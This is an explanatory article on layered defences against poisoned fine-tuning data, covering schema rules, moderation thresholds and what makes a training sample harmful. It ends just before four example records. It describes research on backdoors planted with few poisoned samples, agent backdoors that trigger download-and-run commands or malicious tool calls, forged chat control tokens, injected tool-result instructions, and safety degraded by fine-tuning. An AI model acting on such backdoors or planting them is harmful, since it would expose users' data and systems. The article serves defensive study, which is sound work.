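# Schema validation and moderation filters as layered defences against poisoned fine-tuning data

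## How fine-tuning works and who can add data to it

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own tasks, such as answering customers in the company's style. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of only ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. A person who can add even a modest number of examples can therefore change the model.

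In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One layered defence requires the data to pass two automatic checks before training begins. Schema validation tests whether each record has the required fields, types, order and limits, regardless of what the record means. A moderation classifier is a model that scores the text against a list of harm categories or a written policy. How much poisoning these checks can stop depends on what training does with a record and who supplied it.

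### What a record holds and what training does with it

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest and most common method, each record in the set is a training sample containing a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a chat format in which the prompt consists of a system message with standing instructions and a user message. The target answer follows in an assistant message.

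A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the target answer. Qi and colleagues write the aim as finding the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

where θ stands for the original weights, m for the number of samples, and s, u and a for the system message, user message and target answer of each sample. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so in effect the sum runs over every token of every answer. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the total. Once training has raised that probability to 0.5, the same token adds about 0.7. The training program changes the weights in small steps, one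 batch of samples at a time, in the direction that lowers the total.

The formula has no term for truth or harm, so an answer field that contains instructions for a crime affects the weights in the same way as one that contains a correct refund policy. The formula also explains why a sentence's position in the record matters. A dangerous question trains the model to refuse if a refusal follows it, and to help if real help follows.

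However, fine-tuning software does not always train the model only on answers. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* trains only on the completion by default when records are split into prompt and completion. When records are plain conversations, it also trains the model to produce the user's messages unless the operator turns on a setting to exclude them. Without that setting, a check that covered only the answers would miss part of what the model learns.

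*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains added pairs of narrow matrices whose products adjust the frozen weights' output. This can cut the trainable share of a very large model to 0.01%, and it doesn't change the training objective.

Other kinds of fine-tuning use samples with different contents. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* describes a preference-tuning sample as a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. A sample for reinforcement fine-tuning need not contain a target answer. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, it consists of a prompt and some reference values, which an automatic grader uses to score the answers the model produces during training.

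### One conversation from collection to release

OpenAI recommends historical and logged data as raw material for fine-tuning, and customer-service desks have plenty of both. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this sort at Airbnb and a trial of it with 40 support agents on more than 5,000 cases. A guest might, for example, write in because the host has cancelled and ask who will pay for a hotel.

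The system looks up the relevant policies and a language model drafts two replies. A human agent picks the better one, notes whether they used it and why, marks which retrieved documents were relevant and adds any that were missing. The entry form can already reject empty fields at this stage, while the operator still knows which agent wrote the entry and which case it concerns. A human expert and a language model then compare the agent's notes with the actual conversation and flag conflicts.

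The conversation next goes into storage with thousands of others. The operator can compute a cryptographic hash of the stored file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compute it again before training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists the same precaution for training data that developers download from the web. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the first hash was computed, but not whether it already contained poisoned data.

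Before training, Airbnb's pipeline filters the pooled records. Rules drop those with poor review scores or only a weak preference between the two replies, and a language model acting as judge drops those that follow the prompt badly. The judge removed 34.5% of the examples meant for the model that writes replies. Zhao and colleagues built these filters to catch inconsistent and invented answers, and neither filter targets deliberately planted records. Schema validation and moderation would also fit naturally at this stage, because the records are nearly in their final form and a program can compare them with each other now that they are pooled.

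Airbnb then retrains its models, often with LoRA, runs them on a fixed set of test cases and puts them into service. A check at this stage can examine the model instead of the data. OpenAI, for example, tests tuned models in 13 harm categories and blocks a model that fails too many tests in any category. Airbnb's retrained model drafts replies for the next guests, and those conversations feed the next round of training, so a fault that gets through once can end up in later training data.

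### Who runs such pipelines in late 2026

A company that does not want to run the training itself can send its file to a hosted service. OpenAI runs such a service but will stop accepting new self-serve jobs in January 2027. Thinking Machines Lab made its service, Tinker, generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tinker trains LoRA add-ons for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, customers call its basic training operations from their own code, so they control parts of the training as well as the data.

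Other developers download an open-weight model and tune it themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The derivatives it studied more closely included some whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. In this setting, no one else can screen the data before it changes the weights, so a check exists only if the developer installs one.

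Laboratories that build models also fine-tune them during post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 after post-training that began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from other open-weight models. Most of the computing then went into reinforcement learning, according to Raschka's notes on the model. One of the open-weight models was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A laboratory's training samples may therefore come from another company's model, with no human author to vet.

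### Three sources of bad data

Bad samples can come from a customer who wants a harmful model, from an outsider who contaminates data that someone else will use, or from a developer who means no harm. Each controls different things and leaves different evidence.

Qi and colleagues study a customer who uploads a dataset to a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer writes every sample, while the vendor runs the training, keeps the weights and returns access to the finished model. When they attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer could control only the data and the number of passes through it. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made the model responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. NIST classifies this capability as "model control", which covers anyone able to change a model's parameters, whether through a fine-tuning service or through open weights.

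The defender here is the vendor, which can inspect the whole file, the account that sent it and the tuned model on its own machines. But the customer controls the entire dataset and can design it around the vendor's checks. The customer can also use the same data to fine-tune an open-weight model, where the vendor can't see any of it.

NIST uses the term "training data control" for an outsider's power over a subset of the training samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of samples at will but does not run the training. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears mainly when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. They note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, which could give an attacker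 access, but concede that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning through the public web.

Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned samples mainly determined whether a backdoor took hold during fine-tuning, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, mixing the poisoned samples with varying amounts of clean data. When they trained models from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were also enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

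In this case, the defender sees a mostly sound file from people it chose to trust, and then a model that behaves normally in ordinary tests because those tests lack the trigger. The defender's one advantage over the vendor in the customer's case is that the data's owner is on its side. If the owner recorded who supplied each sample, the defender can trace a suspicious one to its source.

An honest developer controls the data and often the training too. There is no attacker in this case, so the word "poisoning" does not apply. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, though less than an attack did. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide much more extensive evidence in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models using only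 benign data, and 84 of these complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model.

The dataset mattered a good deal. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, pushed all 21 LoRA-tuned versions of the seven main models past the 10-point line, while the school mathematics problems of GSM8K did so in only one model. Full fine-tuning, which Cao and colleagues tried on two models, did more damage than LoRA. Even with the same model and dataset, runs with different random seeds differed by as much as 26 points. In 4 of the 40 pairings of model and dataset, some runs crossed the line and others stayed below it, so checking the dataset alone could not have classified all of those runs correctly.

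Medical tuning has had similarly uneven effects on the safety of published models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports worse safety after tuning in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but better safety in UltraMedical. A defender who inspects such data will usually find nothing objectionable, since each sample is what it appears to be and the damage appears only in the tuned model.

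### Miss rate, false positive rate and threshold

Two numbers describe how well a check sorts samples. The miss rate is the share of harmful samples it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless samples it flags. A moderation classifier usually gives each sample a score, for example from 0 to 1, and the operator picks a decision threshold, the score at which the classifier starts flagging samples. The counts below are invented and assume a set of 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless samples.

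| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 200 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 9,950 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses 20 of the 100 harmful samples, a miss rate of 20%, and flags 200 of the 10,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets 20 more harmful samples into training, which doubles the miss rate to 40%, but flags 150 fewer harmless ones, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.5%. Even with a low false positive rate, most flagged samples can be harmless, because harmless samples are far more numerous. At 0.5, 200 of the 280 flagged samples are harmless.

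The number of missed samples deserves as much attention as the rate. Twenty is twice as many as Qi and colleagues needed against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is loose because their ten examples made up the whole dataset. Still, the results of Souly and colleagues give little reason to expect the 9,800 clean samples to cancel out the twenty missed ones, at least when the attacker wants to plant a backdoor.

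A threshold can also stop working even when a classifier's scores still distinguish harmful from harmless text. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original models, then applied it to the tuned versions with the same threshold. In the versions with weakened refusals, at the last token before the answer, the probe missed a median 39% of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost every time, so a new threshold would have separated them. The probe classified requests, not training samples, but a moderation classifier can fail in the same way when an operator sets its threshold on one kind of text and applies it to another. The operator needs a test set of samples already labelled harmful or harmless to detect the problem.

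## What makes a training sample harmful

Anyone labelling a test set of training samples has to decide which ones count as harmful. The word has three meanings, and a sample often fits one but not the others. A sample is harmful by content if its text is objectionable, such as a threat or instructions for making a weapon. It is harmful by intent if someone planted it to make the model behave in a way its owner would not want. It is harmful by effect if training on it makes the model behave worse.

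A moderation classifier scores text, so it can judge only content. Intent may not show in the sample. For example, a wrong figure in a refund policy looks the same whether someone entered it by mistake or as sabotage. Evidence of intent has to come from records of who supplied the sample or from a pattern across many samples from one account. Defenders care mostly about effect, although a company may have legal reasons to keep some content out of its files regardless of its effect on the model. Effect is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on the starting model, the rest of the data and the training settings as well as on the sample.

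### Defining effect by removal

Take a dataset D and a sample, or a group of samples, S within it. Choose a measure of harm H, such as the percentage of harmful requests in a fixed test that the model fulfils. Train the model on all of D, then go back to the same starting model and train it on D without S. The effect of S is the difference in harm between the two:

$$\text{Effect}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(D)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[H(D\setminus S)\big]$$

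Here H(D) is the harm measured in a model trained on D, D∖S is the dataset without S, and 𝔼 is the average over repeated training runs. A positive effect means that S made the model more harmful, and a negative effect means that S made it less harmful. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the same comparison the "leave-group-out effect". The average is necessary because the differences that Cao and colleagues found between random seeds would otherwise hide the effect of almost any single sample.

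In the ten-example attack that Qi and colleagues carried out in 2023, S was the whole dataset, so removing it leaves the original model and its effect is unusually easy to isolate. They took explicitly harmful requests and answers from a public collection of red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them for five passes. Before and after training, they gave the model 330 other harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, with the same system message. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. The rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, so the joint effect of the ten examples was 87 percentage points. With Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five updates to the weights.

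These figures depend on the test as well as the data. A model that had started giving wrong tax advice would have scored no worse on those 330 requests. Both models are also long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that a tiny dataset can have a large effect than of what the same ten examples would do to a current model.

### Why single effects need not add up

Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 and on 100 harmful examples, which gave harmfulness rates of 87.0% and 91.8%. Going from 10 examples to 100 therefore raised the rate by only three points. Once a model complies with nearly every request, more examples can make little difference. Removing one example from the set of 100 would probably hardly change the rate, because the other 99 would still train the model to comply. The sum of 100 such individual effects would be far below the 90 points that the whole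 set produced.

The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the gap. They fitted a curve to the share of harmful requests that their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models fulfilled when the trigger was present:

$$\text{success rate}=0.86\cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

where n is the total number of samples and β the number of poisoned ones. For 50 poisoned samples among 10,000, the curve gives a success rate of about 86%. Taking out one poisoned sample lowers it by about 0.07 points, so the fifty single effects add up to roughly 3.4 points. Taking out all fifty lowers it by about 86 points, to almost nothing. Souly and colleagues warn that many other curves would fit their results about as well, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But any curve that flattens out at the top will produce a gap of this kind.

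A single poisoned sample can also have no effect because there are too few others for the attack to succeed. In Souly and colleagues' from-scratch experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. A group of 100 such documents is therefore harmless alone but may determine whether the attack succeeds if 150 more are present. In homeopathic learning, adding clean samples makes poisoned ones take effect as a backdoor, so the removal definition would count the clean samples as harmful too.

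Retraining a large model once for every sample, let alone every group of samples, is impractical. Influence functions instead estimate a sample's effect by calculating how the model would change if the sample counted very slightly more or less during training, then extrapolating to its removal. For a group, the standard version adds the individual estimates together. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that this additivity comes from the approximation, and that the real effect of retraining need not be additive. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that related samples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

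In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared predicted and actual effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets. They found a surprisingly strong correlation, even where the errors were large, but their theoretical analysis showed that it need not hold in general. A defender might reasonably use influence estimates to choose which groups to inspect first. But low estimates for each of fifty samples would not show that the fifty are harmless together. A sample-level check has the same limitation, because it judges each training sample without regard to the others.

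### Four hard cases

The three meanings give different answers for some quite ordinary samples.

| Sample | Harmful by content? | Harmful by intent? | Harmful by effect? | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat labelled "threat", for training a threat detector | Yes | No | No, it helps the detector | A moderation classifier, as a false positive |
| A dangerous request followed by a refusal | The request is, the answer isn't | No | Usually the reverse | A moderation classifier, as a false positive |
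| A polite answer with a wrong drug dose | Only to a reader who knows the right dose | Impossible to tell from the text | Yes, if the test covers doses | A numerical limit or an expert reviewer |
| A harmless answer tied to a trigger | No | Yes | Only when the trigger is present | A comparison across samples |

A company that wants a model to detect threats must train it on real ones. In each sample, the user's message contains the threat and the target answer is a one-word label. A filter that scores only the message will flag it, and if the filter discards everything it flags, the detector will have no threats to learn from. Either of two changes would make the sample harmful in its effect on the model. If the label were "harmless", the model would learn to overlook threats, even though the objectionable text would be the same. If the software trained the model on users' messages as well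 as on answers, the model would also learn to write threats. Schema validation can confirm that the label is one of the permitted words, but not that it is correct.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of refusals by adding pairs of harmful requests and refusals to their 100 harmful examples and again training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the result. Ten such pairs reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, 50 pairs to 26.4% and 100 pairs to 23.0%. The refusals did not bring the rate back to the original 1.8%, but by the removal definition they were clearly protective, since removing them would make the model worse. A classifier that scores only the request may discard these samples. One that scores the request and the answer together is more likely to distinguish a refusal from real help.

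A polite answer that advises a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller contains no hostile wording, so a classifier built around categories such as hate, violence and self-harm is unlikely to flag it. A structural check will accept the answer as ordinary text. If the dose has its own numerical field with an upper limit, the same check could reject a tenfold error, but not a smaller, more plausible one. A reviewer with a drug reference could catch both, but could not tell whether the author was careless or malicious. Whether the operator notices the harm after training depends heavily on what they measure. Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests would probably reveal nothing, while asking it about doses might expose the error immediately. If the data contains many such answers, the damage may extend beyond medicine, because models trained on a narrow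 kind of flawed data sometimes acquire broad bad behaviour, a result known as emergent misalignment.

The harmless answer tied to a trigger needs a more exact account of a backdoor. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe one with two functions. The first, τ, puts the trigger into an ordinary input x. The other, π, turns the proper output y into the one the attacker wants, called the payload. The poisoned samples are pairs of τ(x) and π(y), and they sit among ordinary pairs of x and y. Two rates then describe the trained model f:

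$$\text{attack success rate}=\Pr\big[f(\tau(x))=\pi(y)\big]$$

$$\text{false-trigger rate}=\Pr\big[f(x)=\pi(y)\big]$$

A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate near zero. Under the removal definition, the measured effect of the same samples is therefore large when the test inputs contain the trigger and close to zero when they don't. An operator who tests without the trigger may conclude that the samples did no harm.

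Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of clean and poisoned samples. The clean samples were English questions with English answers. In the poisoned ones, the question ended with a trigger phrase and the answer was in German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. Each poisoned record had the right structure and a civil answer, so it contained nothing that a structural check or a moderation classifier is designed to reject. A check that compares samples across the dataset could detect that every German answer follows the same odd phrase.

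This is an easy version of the problem because German answers are conspicuous. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of it, so a person could read the whole dataset without noticing the trait.

### How little fine-tuning data it takes

Qi and colleagues also measured how much harm benign datasets could do. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of general instructions, and the Llama model also on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. Each run made one pass over the data. They tested the models with the same 330 harmful requests and graded the responses as before.

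| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system message. All five rates rose, so by the removal definition each dataset as a whole was harmful, even though nobody had planted anything in it. The training settings were part of the cause. When the Llama model was trained on Alpaca with smaller batches and a higher learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger, the harmfulness rate generally rose further. Mixing refusals into Alpaca lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 1,000 refusals worked no better than 250. The rate was 21.8% with 250 and 22.1%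 with 1,000.

Backdoors took more samples than the ten-example attack, but still very few. Souly and colleagues closely examined one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. When they replaced the trigger with a similar phrase, the model behaved properly 93% of the time.

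A defender cannot treat any fixed number of poisoned samples as safe. With a dataset of 1,000 samples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned ones for the language-switching backdoor to pass 80% success at their highest learning rate, and 90 at their lowest. A filter that lets 20 through might therefore be adequate for one training run but not for another on the same data. Order also mattered in the Llama experiments, where a long stretch of clean training reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero if all the poisoned samples came first. Deliberate repair worked faster after the language-switching attack, when another 50 to 100 samples in which the model answered German questions in English made the backdoor much less effective, but did not remove it completely. To choose such samples, however, the defender has to know or guess what the backdoor does.

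### Poison that arrives before fine-tuning

Pretraining is a model's initial training on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can add to this text by publishing web pages, without access to any company's files. Results from pretraining do not carry over directly to fine-tuning, because a model learns from far more text in pretraining and then goes through several more stages of training.

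*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an early experiment, measured the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the data planted several kinds of behaviour, and 0.001% was enough for the simplest, in which the model produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, which contradicts the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage and that attacks therefore become harder as training sets grow. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Their trigger also produced gibberish, and they measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is. They considered the damage noticeable at a rise of 50, and 250 documents caused a rise of more than 200.

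A backdoor that makes a chatbot produce gibberish is easy to plant but mainly a nuisance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant one that would make an agent issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoning at most 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

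The attack worked best when the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's ordinary request. With 0.1% poison, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of the test prompts containing such a path. That figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. On ordinary command-line tasks without a trigger, the poisoned models never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

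The success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for that prediction. Their results also show that 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed, is not enough for every payload. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When they cut this to 2,500, still ten times Souly's number, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts. The comparison is rough because that test used the weaker, rare-string trigger and a single training run, but training a model to take a specific action that must survive later training seems to require much more poison than training it to produce gibberish.

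The clean training that followed did little to remove the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of the process. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning almost eliminated a language-switching backdoor from pretraining. One likely reason is that their fine-tuning samples directly taught the opposite behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has no reason to include such samples. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, all of the poison was in the base model before fine-tuning began, so checks on the fine-tuning data could not have found it.

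### What an outsider could gain

An attacker can do more harm with a coding agent than with a chatbot that writes harmful text on request, because the agent can edit files and run commands, often with its user's permissions. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine.

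Three of the Microsoft researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measured how reliable such an attack can be. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models to take a malicious action when a trigger appeared anywhere in the material the agent was working on. The actions they tested could expose the user's data, tamper with it or make the system unusable. The backdoor succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean version on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them.

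Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses all the data, runs the training and publishes the model, which is far more control than a contractor who slips samples into someone else's dataset would have. Fine-tuning on the poisoned samples alone made the models worse at coding, which an owner might notice. A round of reinforcement learning afterwards restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. A contractor could not order that round, but many developers run reinforcement learning after fine-tuning anyway, and might repair the coding loss without learning what caused it.

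The payload was a tool call, an instruction that names a tool and supplies its arguments in a prescribed format. The attack works only if the call follows that format, because the agent's software cannot execute it otherwise. A training sample that teaches the attack can therefore satisfy the same structural rules as one that teaches the agent to search a folder.

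## Schema validation: what a structural check can establish

A schema is a set of rules that a record either meets or fails. Schema validation applies every rule to every record, and a record r passes only if it meets them all:

$$\text{pass}(r)=R_1(r)\wedge R_2(r)\wedge\dots\wedge R_k(r)$$

A schema check accepts a training record only if the record passes every rule. Each rule is pass or fail, so unlike a moderation classifier, the check gives no score and needs no threshold. A rule is structural if a program can apply it without interpreting the text. For example, a limit of 4,000 characters on an answer is structural, but a requirement that the answer be correct is not.

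Companies that run fine-tuning services publish schema rules for their customers' training data. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2* contains an unusually full set. Most such rules are meant to keep a training job from failing or a model from learning nonsense, but several also limit what an attacker can do.

### From the file to its fields

A program first has to parse the file, which means converting its bytes into fields and values. The usual format is JSONL, in which each line is a complete JSON object. A JSON object is a set of named fields that hold text, numbers, lists or further objects. Parsing fails when an upload breaks off halfway or a quotation mark is missing. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also requires a particular character encoding. If a program reads the file with the wrong encoding, accented letters become garbled, and the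 model is trained on the garbled text. A strict parser also rejects an object that contains the same field name twice, because some parsers keep the first value and others the last.

Rules on required fields and types catch faulty exports, such as a record with no answer or with a case number where the answer should be. The right fields depend on the training method, so the service described in NVIDIA's *Dataset Format Requirements* picks the schema by training type. Each message in a chat record needs a role and some content. A record for an embedding model, which helps search engines match texts, needs a query, a matching document and at least one that doesn't match. Such rules can be weaker than they look. The program in AWS's *Add dataset validation script for Nova Understanding models* (2025) rejects a message with empty text but accepts a single space, because it only counts characters.

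A schema is open if it accepts undeclared fields and closed if it rejects them. The AWS script does not reject undeclared fields, and AWS's *Prepare data for open-weight models* explicitly allows extra fields for the program that grades answers. An open schema is convenient, but it leaves a place for text that no other rule covers. That text is harmless unless a later program uses it, as a conversion script would if it joined all the text in a record into one string. A closed schema prevents this and also catches misspelt field names.

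Rules on roles determine who can speak and when. For Nova 2, the first message must come from the user and the last from the assistant, and the two must alternate. These rules catch many records in which an export has swapped the speakers. Training on such records would teach the model to write customers' complaints. The rules also stop a contributor from inventing a role such as "administrator" and using it to give orders. However, Nova 2 keeps the system message in a separate optional field, where a contributor could still write standing instructions. An operator whose assistant always runs with the same system message can close that gap by requiring exactly that text in every record.

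The chat template, the program that joins the messages of a conversation into the single stream of text that the model receives, is a poor substitute for a list of permitted roles. The template in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stops with an error if user messages are not in the expected positions. But it copies every role name into the stream unchanged, so it would accept an invented role in an assistant's position.

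### Length, number and characters

Nova 2 accepts examples of up to 32,000 tokens and datasets of 8 to 20,000 samples. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* gives a range of 32 to 10,000 lines for an older service. Length limits keep out log files pasted in by accident and make it harder to bury a passage where no reviewer will read it. Limits on the number of samples catch an export that has run many times or a contributor who submits too many examples.

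Limits on dataset size do nothing against a small attack. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples, which is enough to meet Nova 2's minimum of eight. Since Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters most, a cap on each contributor would help more than a cap on the total. If each account could submit only ten samples, an attacker who needs 50 would have to control five accounts.

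The same visible text can also have several encodings. The letter é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, defines normalisation forms that convert such variants to a single version. Without normalisation, two records that look identical can count as different, and a rule that matches one spelling can miss another. However, the more aggressive forms turn x² into x2, which would corrupt a mathematics dataset. Persian spelling and some emoji depend on invisible characters, so flagging these characters for human review is safer than deleting them silently.

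### Reserved control tokens

The chat template marks the start and end of each message with special strings. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, converts each of these strings into a reserved control token. In post-training, the model learns that these tokens separate the speakers. If a contributor types one of these strings inside a message, the tokenizer may convert that too. The role check would then find one user message, but the model would receive messages from two speakers.

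Training data can contain false turn markers by accident. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Nova Forge SDK series part 2*, a guide to tuning Amazon's models, warns that the model may mistake a role name followed by a colon for the start of a new turn, which corrupts the training. The guide recommends inserting a space before the colon. Nova 2 training jobs fail if a prompt contains such a string, which will produce false positives, because an ordinary support ticket may contain "system" followed by a colon and a version number.

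Each model family marks the same roles differently, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, so the list of reserved strings depends on the model. Tokenizers also have an option to encode control strings as ordinary text, which Willison (2024) described after noting that many programs fail to encode them this way. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that all converted control strings inside a user's message into reserved tokens. Even with the option on, 56.6% still converted at least one, most often a string that marks a tool call or a passage of reasoning. A plain search for the listed strings did better, blocking all 16,415 altered spellings that Yang and colleagues generated, 27.3% of which produced a reserved token without a defence.

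It is less clear how much the reserved token itself matters. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an agent's tool results and surrounded them with forged message boundaries. They kept the characters the same and varied only whether the model received the boundaries as reserved tokens or as ordinary text. Ordinary text lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. Yang and colleagues tested a forged user message and found a much smaller drop, from 99.9% to 92.8%, when the prompt had no other defence. The drop was larger when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. On one model, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 23.3%.

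Both teams attacked finished models through their prompts, so neither measured what a forged boundary does during fine-tuning. The rule is still worth having for customer-service data, where hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to write these strings, but a dataset about chat software may need to include them. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could copy, count or edit control strings. Deleting the strings from the input cut accuracy from 8.5% to 2.2%, while their own method, which keeps the text but never converts it into reserved tokens, raised it to 59.9%.

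### Tool calls and duplicates

Samples for training an agent also contain tool calls. Under the Nova 2 rules, only the assistant may call a tool, and the call must name a tool that the record defines. Each result must refer to an earlier call, and no two results may refer to the same one. These rules catch calls that the agent's software could not execute and results that belong to another conversation.

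Structural checks don't establish which tools are acceptable, because each record supplies its own list of tools. A contributor can define a tool that deletes files and then call it correctly. The operator therefore needs its own list of permitted tools and, where possible, limits on their arguments. In one of NVIDIA's sample records, a tool that looks up crime reports takes a date. The description specifies a year and month, but the declared type is text, so a type check would accept a whole paragraph. Even strict limits would not stop a backdoor whose payload used a permitted tool with plausible arguments.

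Training adds up the errors from every record, so a record that appears fifty times affects the weights as much as a single record that counts fifty times. Accidental duplicates often come from exporting the same conversations twice, and an attacker can add copies on purpose. AWS recommends removing duplicates, although its validation script doesn't look for them. Finding them requires a dataset-level check, which examines samples together. A program can find exact copies with little computation by comparing a hash of each normalised record, but it will miss copies with small changes. An attack that pairs one trigger with many different questions produces no exact copies.

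### Four records and their verdicts

A short schema for a travel company's customer-service chats might have four rules:

1. The record has one field, `messages`, and no others.
2. `messages` is a list of 2 to 20 messages, each with exactly two text fields, `role` and `content`.
3. Each role is `user` or `assistant`. The user comes first, the two alternate, and the assistant comes last.
4. Each `content` field has 1 to 4,000 characters after normalisation and contains no reserved control string.

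In each of the following records, a guest asks who will pay for a hotel after a host has cancelled.

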